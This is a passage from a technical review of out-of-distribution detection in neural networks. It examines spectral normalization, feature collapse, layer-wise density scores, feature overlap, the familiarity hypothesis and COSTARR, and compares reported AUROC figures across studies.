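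Mukhoti and colleagues also tested the scores in active learning, where a model repeatedly picks the images that a person should label next. The pool contained 1,000 clean digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones, so a good score had to find images that were unfamiliar, not just unclear. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images, while a network that picked images by softmax entropy never exceeded about 50%. Feature density from a VGG-16 did much worse than DDU, but so did SNGP and DUQ, which both constrain their extractors. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this to SNGP's and DUQ's scores, which don't separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity. DUQ, for example, places an ambiguous digit between two class centres, where K_c is as low as it would be for an unfamiliar image.

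### What the constraint guarantees

If g has a Lipschitz constant of at most α < 1, a residual block x + g(x) preserves at least a fraction 1 − α of the distance between two inputs. Across ten blocks with α = 0.9, the guaranteed fraction is only 10^−10.

In 2021, van Amersfoort and colleagues set the spectral normalization limit to 3 on CIFAR-10 because it was the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Mukhoti and colleagues also used 3 for Dirty-MNIST.

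A block under this limit can erase one of its inputs. In the two-feature example, if g(x1, x2) = (0, −x2), the block outputs (x1, 0), so (1, 1000) and (1, 0) have the same features. Two small layers with ReLU units between them can compute this g exactly, since −x2 is ReLU(−x2) minus ReLU(x2), and neither layer stretches its input by more than 1.41. Spectral normalization with a limit of 3 would not change either layer.

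The limit also applies to each layer, not to the whole block. Each block in a Wide ResNet contains two convolutions, so g could multiply distances by 9 even without counting the batch normalization layers. In 15 ordinary Wide ResNets, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that 95% of the channels in those layers had a stretching factor above 1, with some as high as about 12. DUE constrains the batch normalization layers too, but SNGP does not, and Mukhoti and colleagues follow SNGP's procedure. For convolutions larger than 1 by 1, the standard algorithm gives a lower bound on the stretching factor, so the true value can exceed the limit without triggering a correction.

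The smaller experiments come closer to the theory. For the half-moons, van Amersfoort and colleagues used a limit of 0.95 in a four-layer residual network, where the bound for the four blocks together is 0.05^4, or about 6 × 10^−6. They used the same limit to predict how individual patients respond to a treatment, from a table of about 750 patients. When the 10% of patients with the most uncertain predictions were referred to an expert, the model's error on the rest was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when patients were referred at random. For an ensemble of five networks, the errors were 0.76 and 1.14. The model's uncertainty was clearly related to its errors, but the comparison did not include a version of the model without the constraint.

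Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertainty estimates are not guaranteed to be correct, and that the downsampling steps break the bi-Lipschitz condition. The success of an experiment with a limit of 3 therefore cannot be credited to a guaranteed lower bound. Spectral normalization may still discourage collapse in ways that the bound does not describe. It may also smooth the features so that Gaussians fit them better, or change training in some other way. Smith and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks preserved low-frequency distances even without spectral normalization, which makes the last two possibilities more likely.

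### Whether a stronger constraint helps more

If the constraint improves detection by preventing collapse, tightening it should improve detection further, at least until accuracy suffers. Postels and colleagues examined this in their 2022 study of single-network uncertainty methods. They trained small networks on MNIST at a range of constraint strengths, then evaluated them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. They measured calibration by how well uncertainty separated right from wrong predictions, a looser sense of the word than the match between confidence and accuracy.

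The correlation between constraint strength and calibration was −0.83 for DUQ, −0.30 for DDU and 0.58 for SNGP. It was clearly positive only for MIR, at 0.76. MIR, introduced by Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020) in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, trains a second network to reconstruct the image from a hidden layer. This forces the layer to keep information the labels don't need, without constraining distances. Postels and colleagues report that OOD detection was also insensitive to the strength of the distance-based constraints. They suggest this is because those constraints rely on Euclidean distance between images, which means little for photographs.

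A weakness of this test is that its extractor may have lacked residual connections. It was a plain network with three hidden layers of 100 units, and its description mentions none. If it had none, spectral normalization could only limit stretching, and in theory would not protect against collapse at any strength. The poor correlation for DDU and SNGP would then be unsurprising. DUQ's penalty does not depend on residual connections, so their absence would not explain its strongly negative correlation.

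The same study also failed to reproduce DDU's best results. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, DDU's AUROC for house numbers was 0.663 (standard deviation 0.073 over five runs), whereas Mukhoti and colleagues report 0.948 for the same architecture and datasets. The 2022 study's networks were less accurate, at about 88% compared with 95%, probably because of a weaker training recipe. Even so, a method that guaranteed well-separated features should not depend so heavily on the recipe.

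MIR and DDU both fit class Gaussians to the features, but MIR keeps information in the features by reconstruction, while DDU preserves distances. MIR did much better when the networks were trained on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.916 on house numbers and 0.840 on CIFAR-100, against 0.663 and 0.638 for DDU. When they were trained on CIFAR-100, the two methods tied on house numbers at 0.809, and DDU was ahead on CIFAR-10 images, at 0.764 against 0.663. The best results in the study mostly came from DCU, which first trains the network to tell individual images apart. It reached 0.992 on house numbers with a CIFAR-10 network, but it also had longer training, heavier data augmentation and higher accuracy than the other methods.

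Good OOD detection did not lead to good error prediction. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other damage, the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions was 0.673 for DDU, 0.782 for plain softmax entropy and 0.850 for an ensemble. On simulated street scenes with changing light and rain, DDU scored 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. SNGP was the only single-network method that consistently beat softmax entropy on the damaged images. Feature density measures how unusual an image is, and a network may classify an unusual image correctly. For example, a damaged photo of a truck may have rare features, which means its features have not collapsed, but the network may still recognize the truck.

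### What earlier layers still contain

Comparing layers within one network avoids the problem of changing architectures. Each layer computes its output from the one before, so no layer can contain information about the image that an earlier layer lacks. If OOD images are easy to separate from familiar ones in the early layers and hard to separate in the last, the layers in between may have erased the difference.

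Postels, Blum and colleagues tested this in 2020 on unconstrained ResNet-18 networks. They compressed the activations of several layers with principal component analysis, fitted five Gaussians per class and used the density as a score. The table gives the AUROC. STL-10 is a set of photographs that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10.

| Training set | OOD set | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Layer 19 | Layer 34 |
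|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.934 | 0.907 |
| SVHN | SVHN, rotated 90° | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.689 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.091 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 0.790 | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.651 |
| CIFAR-10 | White noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.681 |

The white noise results fit the collapse account best. The score separates white noise from CIFAR-10 images perfectly up to layer 19 but poorly at layer 34. The network trained on house numbers shows a milder decline on CIFAR-10 images.

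Rotated house numbers, however, are much easier to detect at the last layer than at the first. The last layer cannot contain more information about the rotation than the first, so the Gaussians must have failed to capture information in the early layers. Postels, Blum and colleagues point out that the early layers of a convolutional network respond to small local patterns, which give little indication that the whole image has been rotated.

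On house numbers, the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network have an AUROC near zero. At layer 9, the density is higher for the house number than for the CIFAR-10 image in 97% of pairs, so reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.971. The layer's features therefore separate the two datasets, but the density ranks them in the wrong order. A user could not know in advance to reverse the score, because the same layers rank STL-10 and white noise correctly. Postels, Blum and colleagues link the reversed ranking to a known fault of generative models, which often assign higher probability to some OOD images than to their own training data.

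Layer 34 has only ten numbers, one per class, so it is the logits and not the feature vector z. The logits omit any information that the last linear layer ignores, even if z still contains it. The fall from 1.000 to 0.681 on white noise therefore places the loss somewhere between layer 19 and the logits, and W rather than f may cause some of it. A fully connected network trained on MNIST gives a cleaner result, because its deepest measured layer appears to be a hidden one. Its AUROC for clothing images fell with depth, from 0.975 at the first layer to 0.922, 0.855 and 0.811. When the same architecture was trained on clothing and tested on digits, its AUROC fell only from 0.985 to 0.978. Loss with depth is therefore common but depends on the training data, as the effect of DUQ's penalty did.

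Postels, Blum and colleagues then added the reconstruction loss that became MIR. As they raised its weight, detection improved for the digit network tested on clothing and the house-number network tested on STL-10. Even a small weight improved detection without noticeably reducing accuracy. This is better evidence for lost information than the spectral normalization results, because the added loss directly trains the network to keep information about the image. But they found no good way to choose the weight. On slightly altered test images, networks with equal accuracy flagged very different numbers of images as unfamiliar, and it was unclear which behaviour was right.

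More recently, Jimenez and Katzfuss turned the idea of using an earlier layer into a method that requires no retraining, which they call probabilistic skip connections. It works on a finished classifier:

1. Set aside the layers that count as collapsed because too little of their variance lies within classes.
2. Among the rest, choose the layer where an image's nearest class centre predicts its label most accurately. If that layer is close to the cutoff, use a neighbouring layer as well.
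3. Compress the activations of the chosen layers into a shorter vector.
4. Fit a probabilistic model, such as class Gaussians or a Gaussian process, to that vector and use it to score new images.

The selection rule is a compromise between very early layers, which keep a lot of detail but don't separate the classes, and very late ones, which separate the classes but may have discarded the rest. Jimenez and Katzfuss report that their method matches or exceeds single-network methods that need special training, and that a VGG-16 with a skip connection does as well as a ResNet-18 trained with spectral normalization. VGG-16 gained nothing from spectral normalization in the ablation by Mukhoti and colleagues. If an earlier layer of an unmodified VGG-16 can support good detection, then good detection doesn't require constraining the whole extractor.

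The skip connection results, published in 2025, leave open whether f had collapsed. A better score from an earlier layer could mean that the later layers lost the difference between the two sets of inputs, or that a Gaussian fits the earlier layer better. The MNIST network's decline with depth could be explained in the same two ways. A classifier trained to separate the two sets of last-layer features would help show which explanation is right.

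## How much detection error comes from overlapping features

Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks detect most house numbers as out-of-distribution, so the features of house numbers overlap only partly with those of the training images. Pearce and colleagues explain why softmax confidence usually falls on unfamiliar images and estimate how much of the remaining detection error comes from overlap.

### Why confidence usually falls

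One reason is the arrangement of the class directions. Each row of W is a direction in feature space, and features that point along a row give its class a high logit. Pearce and colleagues prove, for equally common classes whose mean features all have the same length, that cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights is lowest when the rows are equally long, sum to zero and make the same angle θ with one another. If the rows have length 1, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1) cos θ, which is zero only if

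cos θ = −1/(K − 1)

This is the arrangement seen in neural collapse, with an angle of 120 degrees for three classes. Trained networks come close to it. In small digit classifiers, ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a public EfficientNet, the offsets were small, the rows were about equally long and the angles were close to the predicted value. With many classes, the angles between the rows of related classes, such as dog breeds, were smaller.

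Even spacing makes confidence fall when features turn away from the nearest class direction. Suppose the three rows are unevenly spaced, at (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The features (1, 0) point along the third row and have a confidence of 0.665. Turning them 26 degrees, to (0.9, −0.44), raises the confidence to 0.700, because no class lies on that side and the first class's logit falls more than the third's. With three rows of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart, the same turn lowers the confidence from 0.691 to 0.642.

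Pearce and colleagues tested this on LeNet networks trained on three classes of digits, with clothing images as the OOD set. They froze W in various arrangements and trained the rest of the network. Every arrangement gave about 99.5% accuracy, but the AUROC was high only when the rows of W were evenly spaced or trained with the rest of the network.

The other reason is filtering. A convolutional filter responds most strongly to a patch that matches its weights, and training shapes the later filters to find whatever distinguishes the training classes. An OOD image seldom contains all of these patterns in a familiar combination, so its feature vector tends to be shorter or to point between the class directions. Pearce and colleagues sum up both effects in an approximate formula:

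confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖z‖ (1/(K − 1) + cos θ)))

Here θ is the angle between z and the nearest class direction. With ten classes, a feature vector of length 10 that points along a class direction has a confidence of 0.9999. Halving its length lowers the confidence to 0.966, turning it 60 degrees away from that direction lowers it to 0.980, and doing both lowers it to 0.702. The formula assumes that the rows are evenly spaced and that z makes the same fixed angle with every other class, so it is more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size.

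Filtering also explains why two-dimensional illustrations make softmax confidence look worse than it is. Two input variables give a network little to extract, and the easiest outliers to draw are magnified training points, whose features grow with them, as in the ReLU theorem. This is less of a problem with photographs. Depth also seems to help. When Pearce and colleagues added layers to networks trained on digits or clothing, accuracy soon levelled off but OOD detection kept improving.

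### Dividing the lost AUROC

To find out what still goes wrong, Pearce and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on each of five datasets and used the other four as OOD inputs. They counted every point of AUROC below 100 as lost and divided the loss in three steps:

1. They computed the AUROC of softmax entropy, then computed it again with the logits divided by ten. Any gain measures saturation, the rounding of confidences to exactly 1.
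2. They replaced entropy with feature density. The further gain measures extrapolation and ambiguity, which mislead entropy more than density.
3. They attributed whatever density still missed to feature overlap.

The table shows averages over five runs. Saturation cost nothing for any of these networks, so it has no column.

| Training set | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, density | Lost to extrapolation and ambiguity | Lost to overlap |
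|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7 | 98.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 88.4 | 92.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

On average, overlap accounts for 7.4 of the 11.6 points lost, or nearly two thirds. Pearce and colleagues conclude that it matters more than extrapolation, contrary to what they take to be the common view. (The caption of their table names saturation as the main cause, which must be a slip, because the same table gives it zero.)

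Extrapolation and ambiguity cause several times as much detection error as overlap on the two sets of simple greyscale images, but overlap causes more on the three sets of colour images. CIFAR-100 alone accounts for almost half of the total error from overlap. Without it, overlap averages 4.9 points and the other causes 4.7. The choice of datasets therefore largely determines which cause is larger on average.

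Pearce and colleagues also give an example of overlap. They trained a network on three classes of clothing, including ankle boots, and then showed it handwritten digits. The digits consistently produced activations like those of the boots, and the network classified them as boots with high confidence.

### Overlap as a remainder

The weak point of this method is the third step, which counts everything that the density score misses as overlap. If the Gaussians fit the features badly, the estimate of overlap goes up although the features have not changed. Pearce and colleagues recognise that the method needs a good density estimate. They varied the number of Gaussians, the form of the covariance and the number of features, and also tried kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every training point, but it did consistently worse. They chose the settings that gave the best OOD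 detection, which overstates how well the density score performs and so slightly lowers the estimate of overlap.

Even a perfect density estimate would not solve the problem, because density is not always the best score. Li and colleagues give an example with a single feature that is Gaussian, with mean 0 for familiar inputs, mean 2 for OOD inputs, and standard deviation 1 for both. Scoring inputs by the true density of the familiar inputs treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual and gives an AUROC of 0.855. Ranking inputs by the value of the feature gives 0.921, the best possible. The method of Pearce and colleagues would attribute 14.5 points to overlap in this example, but the true figure is 7.9.

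The same thing happens with real features. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with a spherical one. OOD detection steadily improved, even as the fit to the in-distribution data steadily worsened. Overlap therefore accounts for at most 7.4 points of detection error in these experiments.

A more direct check is to train a classifier to separate the two sets of features. This classifier is called an oracle because it has seen examples of the OOD classes, which a real detector would not have. In *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, Garrepalli (2022) trained ResNet-34 networks on six classes of CIFAR-10 and used the other four as OOD inputs, and did the same with 80 and 20 classes of CIFAR-100. The oracle was a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. For comparison, Garrepalli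 also trained a second network on all the classes, with the test images included, and fitted an oracle to its features. The table gives the AUROC.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.742 | 0.681 |
| Largest logit | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Isolation forest | 0.593 | 0.510 |
| Oracle on the same features | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| Oracle on features trained with all classes | 0.987 | 0.809 |

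On CIFAR-10, the largest logit falls 12.9 points short of the oracle on the same features, so at least that much of the error comes from the score. Training the features on all classes gains a further 8.2 points. Estimating overlap from the remaining error can be misleading. The isolation forest rates a point as unusual if a few random splits isolate it. From its AUROC, the method of Pearce and colleagues would attribute 40.7 points of error to overlap, but the oracle shows that overlap accounts for at most 9.5 points.

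The CIFAR-100 results are harder to interpret because the oracle reached only 0.809, even with features trained on all 100 classes. Those features should separate the classes better than that, so the random forest probably didn't capture all of the difference between them.

Garrepalli also trained a network to reconstruct its input as well as classify it, much as MIR does. On CIFAR-10, this raised the oracle's AUROC from 0.905 to 0.983, so the features held far more of the information needed to recognise new classes. But the AUROC of the largest logit rose only from 0.776 to 0.787. Reducing overlap helps detection little if the score doesn't use the added information.

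### Pretrained networks

Pearce and colleagues repeated their analysis with an EfficientNet that they pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on one of five datasets (satellite photographs, slides of colorectal tissue, pets, flowers or bean leaves). The other four datasets again served as OOD inputs. The density score averaged an AUROC of 100.0 to one decimal place, so the estimated detection error from overlap was zero.

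These datasets are very different from one another, however, so telling them apart is easy, as with a satellite photograph and a cat. Softmax confidence alone already averaged 99.0, which left almost no room for improvement. The networks also had a different architecture from the ResNet-18s and used much larger images, and there was no version without pretraining for comparison. Pretraining may well reduce overlap, since learning to distinguish 1,000 classes should require a network to extract more from an image than learning to distinguish ten. But it does not do so reliably, because the fine-tuned networks in the experiments on single-domain training separated other domains much less cleanly.

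### The familiarity hypothesis

If an OOD image mostly gives shorter features, a detector may be responding to what the image lacks. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that detectors based on logits succeed mainly because new objects lack familiar features, rather than because the network represents what is new about them. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, an image from those classes had about ten features with an activation above 1, while an image from the other four had about six.

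They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, such as boats, dogs and trains. To find the features that depend on the object, they blurred it in each test photograph, left the background sharp, and checked which activations changed. They then measured how much each type of feature contributed to the drop in the largest logit on new kinds of object, such as cats and sofas. Features that normally respond to a known object and raise its logit accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. For the image that the detector rated as most unusual, these features contributed 6.2 of the total drop of about 7.5.

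Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from the hypothesis and tested them:

- **The largest logit should beat distance to class Gaussians**, because it counts only the features relevant to each class. The AUROC was 0.883 against 0.597 on CIFAR-10 and 0.757 against 0.540 on CIFAR-100.
- **Hiding a familiar object should cause false alarms.** Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540.
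- **Training on additional classes should help**, because it gives the network more specific features. Adding 80 classes to a network with ten known ones raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score still used only the ten original logits.

The first result is the least convincing, since a badly fitted Gaussian would also produce it. The Gaussians used there shared one covariance matrix, and in Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments that choice alone could lower the detection score by 0.08. Feature density also beat entropy on all five training sets in Pearce and colleagues' table. However, their OOD images came from other datasets, whereas Dietterich and Guyer used new classes from the same source, which look much more like the training images. Garrepalli's oracle is a further complication, because its AUROC of 0.905 means that new classes clearly change the features, well beyond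 lowering the largest logit.

Under the hypothesis, a logit score should fail on a photograph that contains both a familiar object and a new one. Dietterich and Guyer expect this but did not test it. A truck parked beside an unknown machine activates all the usual truck features, so the truck logit is high despite the machine. If no features respond to the machine, the photograph also has the same features as one of the truck alone, which is feature collapse. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately.

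New objects that share many features with a known class should also escape detection. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which networks mistake new categories, with high confidence, for very similar training categories. One example is the dogs that landed among the cats in the three-class network of Li and colleagues. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by altering an image to raise any one logit. By contrast, an object that only lacks familiar features should be easy to detect, because its feature values are small and training images seldom fall in that region.

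### Information that small weights suppress

A feature whose weight for a class is near zero has almost no influence on that class's logit. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, argue that these small weights help to separate the known classes but also suppress evidence that an input is unknown. Their score works on a finished network:

1. Find the class with the largest logit.
2. Multiply each feature by its weight for that class, and append the results to the original features.
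3. Measure the angle between this combined vector and its average over correctly classified training images of the class, and convert it to a similarity between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply the similarity by the largest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

In the cat example with a third feature that W ignores, an ordinary cat has the features (2, 1, 0) and an odd input has (2, 1, 8). Both have a cat logit of 3. If the average cat is also at (2, 1, 0), the ordinary cat's similarity to it is 1 and the odd input's is 0.68, so the score separates them.

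Rabinowitz and colleagues found the same pattern in Hiera-H, a large ImageNet network. For one class, the average logit was 8.96 for familiar images and 8.14 for unknown images that the network assigned to that class. The average COSTARR scores for these two groups were 0.647 and 0.369.

The performance measure is the area under a curve that plots the share of familiar images accepted and classified correctly against the share of unknown images accepted. This area cannot exceed the network's accuracy. The table gives the area for NINCO, a set of images chosen to avoid overlap with ImageNet classes. The "features only" version compares the original features with the class averages and uses neither the weighted features nor the logit.

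| Network | Softmax confidence | Largest logit | Features only | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.664 | 0.625 | 0.681 | 0.699 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.754 | 0.735 | 0.773 | 0.782 |
| Hiera-H | 0.760 | 0.706 | 0.809 | 0.812 |

COSTARR beat softmax confidence on every network without changing the extractor, so z still contains some of the information that softmax confidence misses. The results give less support to the claim that a good detector needs both the weighted and the unweighted features, because the original features alone provide between half and nearly all of the improvement.

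Rabinowitz and colleagues also question whether unfamiliar images always have smaller features. An earlier method, PostMax, assumes they have larger ones, and other researchers have reported the opposite. Rabinowitz and colleagues see no consistent pattern across networks and classes. The filtering account of Pearce and colleagues is therefore best read as describing a tendency in only some networks.

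### The case for irreducible error

Li and colleagues draw a much more pessimistic conclusion than Pearce and colleagues. They argue that training a classifier only on familiar classes does not push it to learn what distinguishes those classes from anything else. They also object that classifier uncertainty concerns the label, not the source of the input. A similar objection applies to feature-based scores, which measure only whether the features are unusual.

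In their main experiment, Li and colleagues split the errors of the distance to class Gaussians into parts for four networks trained on ImageNet, two ResNets and two vision transformers. The OOD images were textures, iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD, a set of related classes that are absent from the training data. To measure the first part, they trained a linear oracle on features from both ImageNet and OOD images. They call the gap between its AUROC and a perfect AUROC irreducible error, since they hold that no score computed from the features can remove it.

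The second part comes from features that are irrelevant to the comparison. Li and colleagues reduced the features to their main directions of variation, keeping the number of directions that worked best for each OOD set. This improved the distance score by more than 10 points of AUROC on average, and for the vision transformers it removed nearly all of the error that the oracle showed to be avoidable. However, choosing the number of directions requires OOD data. In one transformer, keeping 32 directions worked best for ImageNet-OOD but made detection of the other two sets worse.

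This part of the error occurs because an engineer who has only familiar images can't tell which feature directions to use, even though the features don't overlap and contain the necessary information. The effect on a deployed system is much the same as that of overlap, but the remedy is a better score or some knowledge of likely OOD inputs rather than a new extractor.

Irreducible error falls slowly as networks get larger. The largest network Li and colleagues tested, a DINOv2 vision transformer, still had over 5 points of irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD. If all of that error came from true overlap, at least a tenth of the OOD images would have features distributed like those of familiar images. The oracle is linear, so the true share may be smaller. The error is irreducible only for scores that use the last features of one fixed network.

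Li and colleagues report total error rates for logit-based scores, which include errors from every cause. Across 14 networks and the same three OOD sets, softmax confidence had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%. On ImageNet-OOD it was 77.4% for a ResNet-50 and 56.2% for the largest DINOv2 network. Some of this error comes from ambiguous familiar images. When the familiar images were ImageNet photographs that fit several labels, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6.

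Similar failures appeared in text. The language model BART, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, had an FPR@95 of 95.6%, no better than chance, on sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so a user who defines OOD by labels would want the model to accept these pairs. On QNLI, which comes from a question-answering dataset, its FPR@95 was 82.6%.

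Li and colleagues also tested whether an extra class for "anything else" solves the problem. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.
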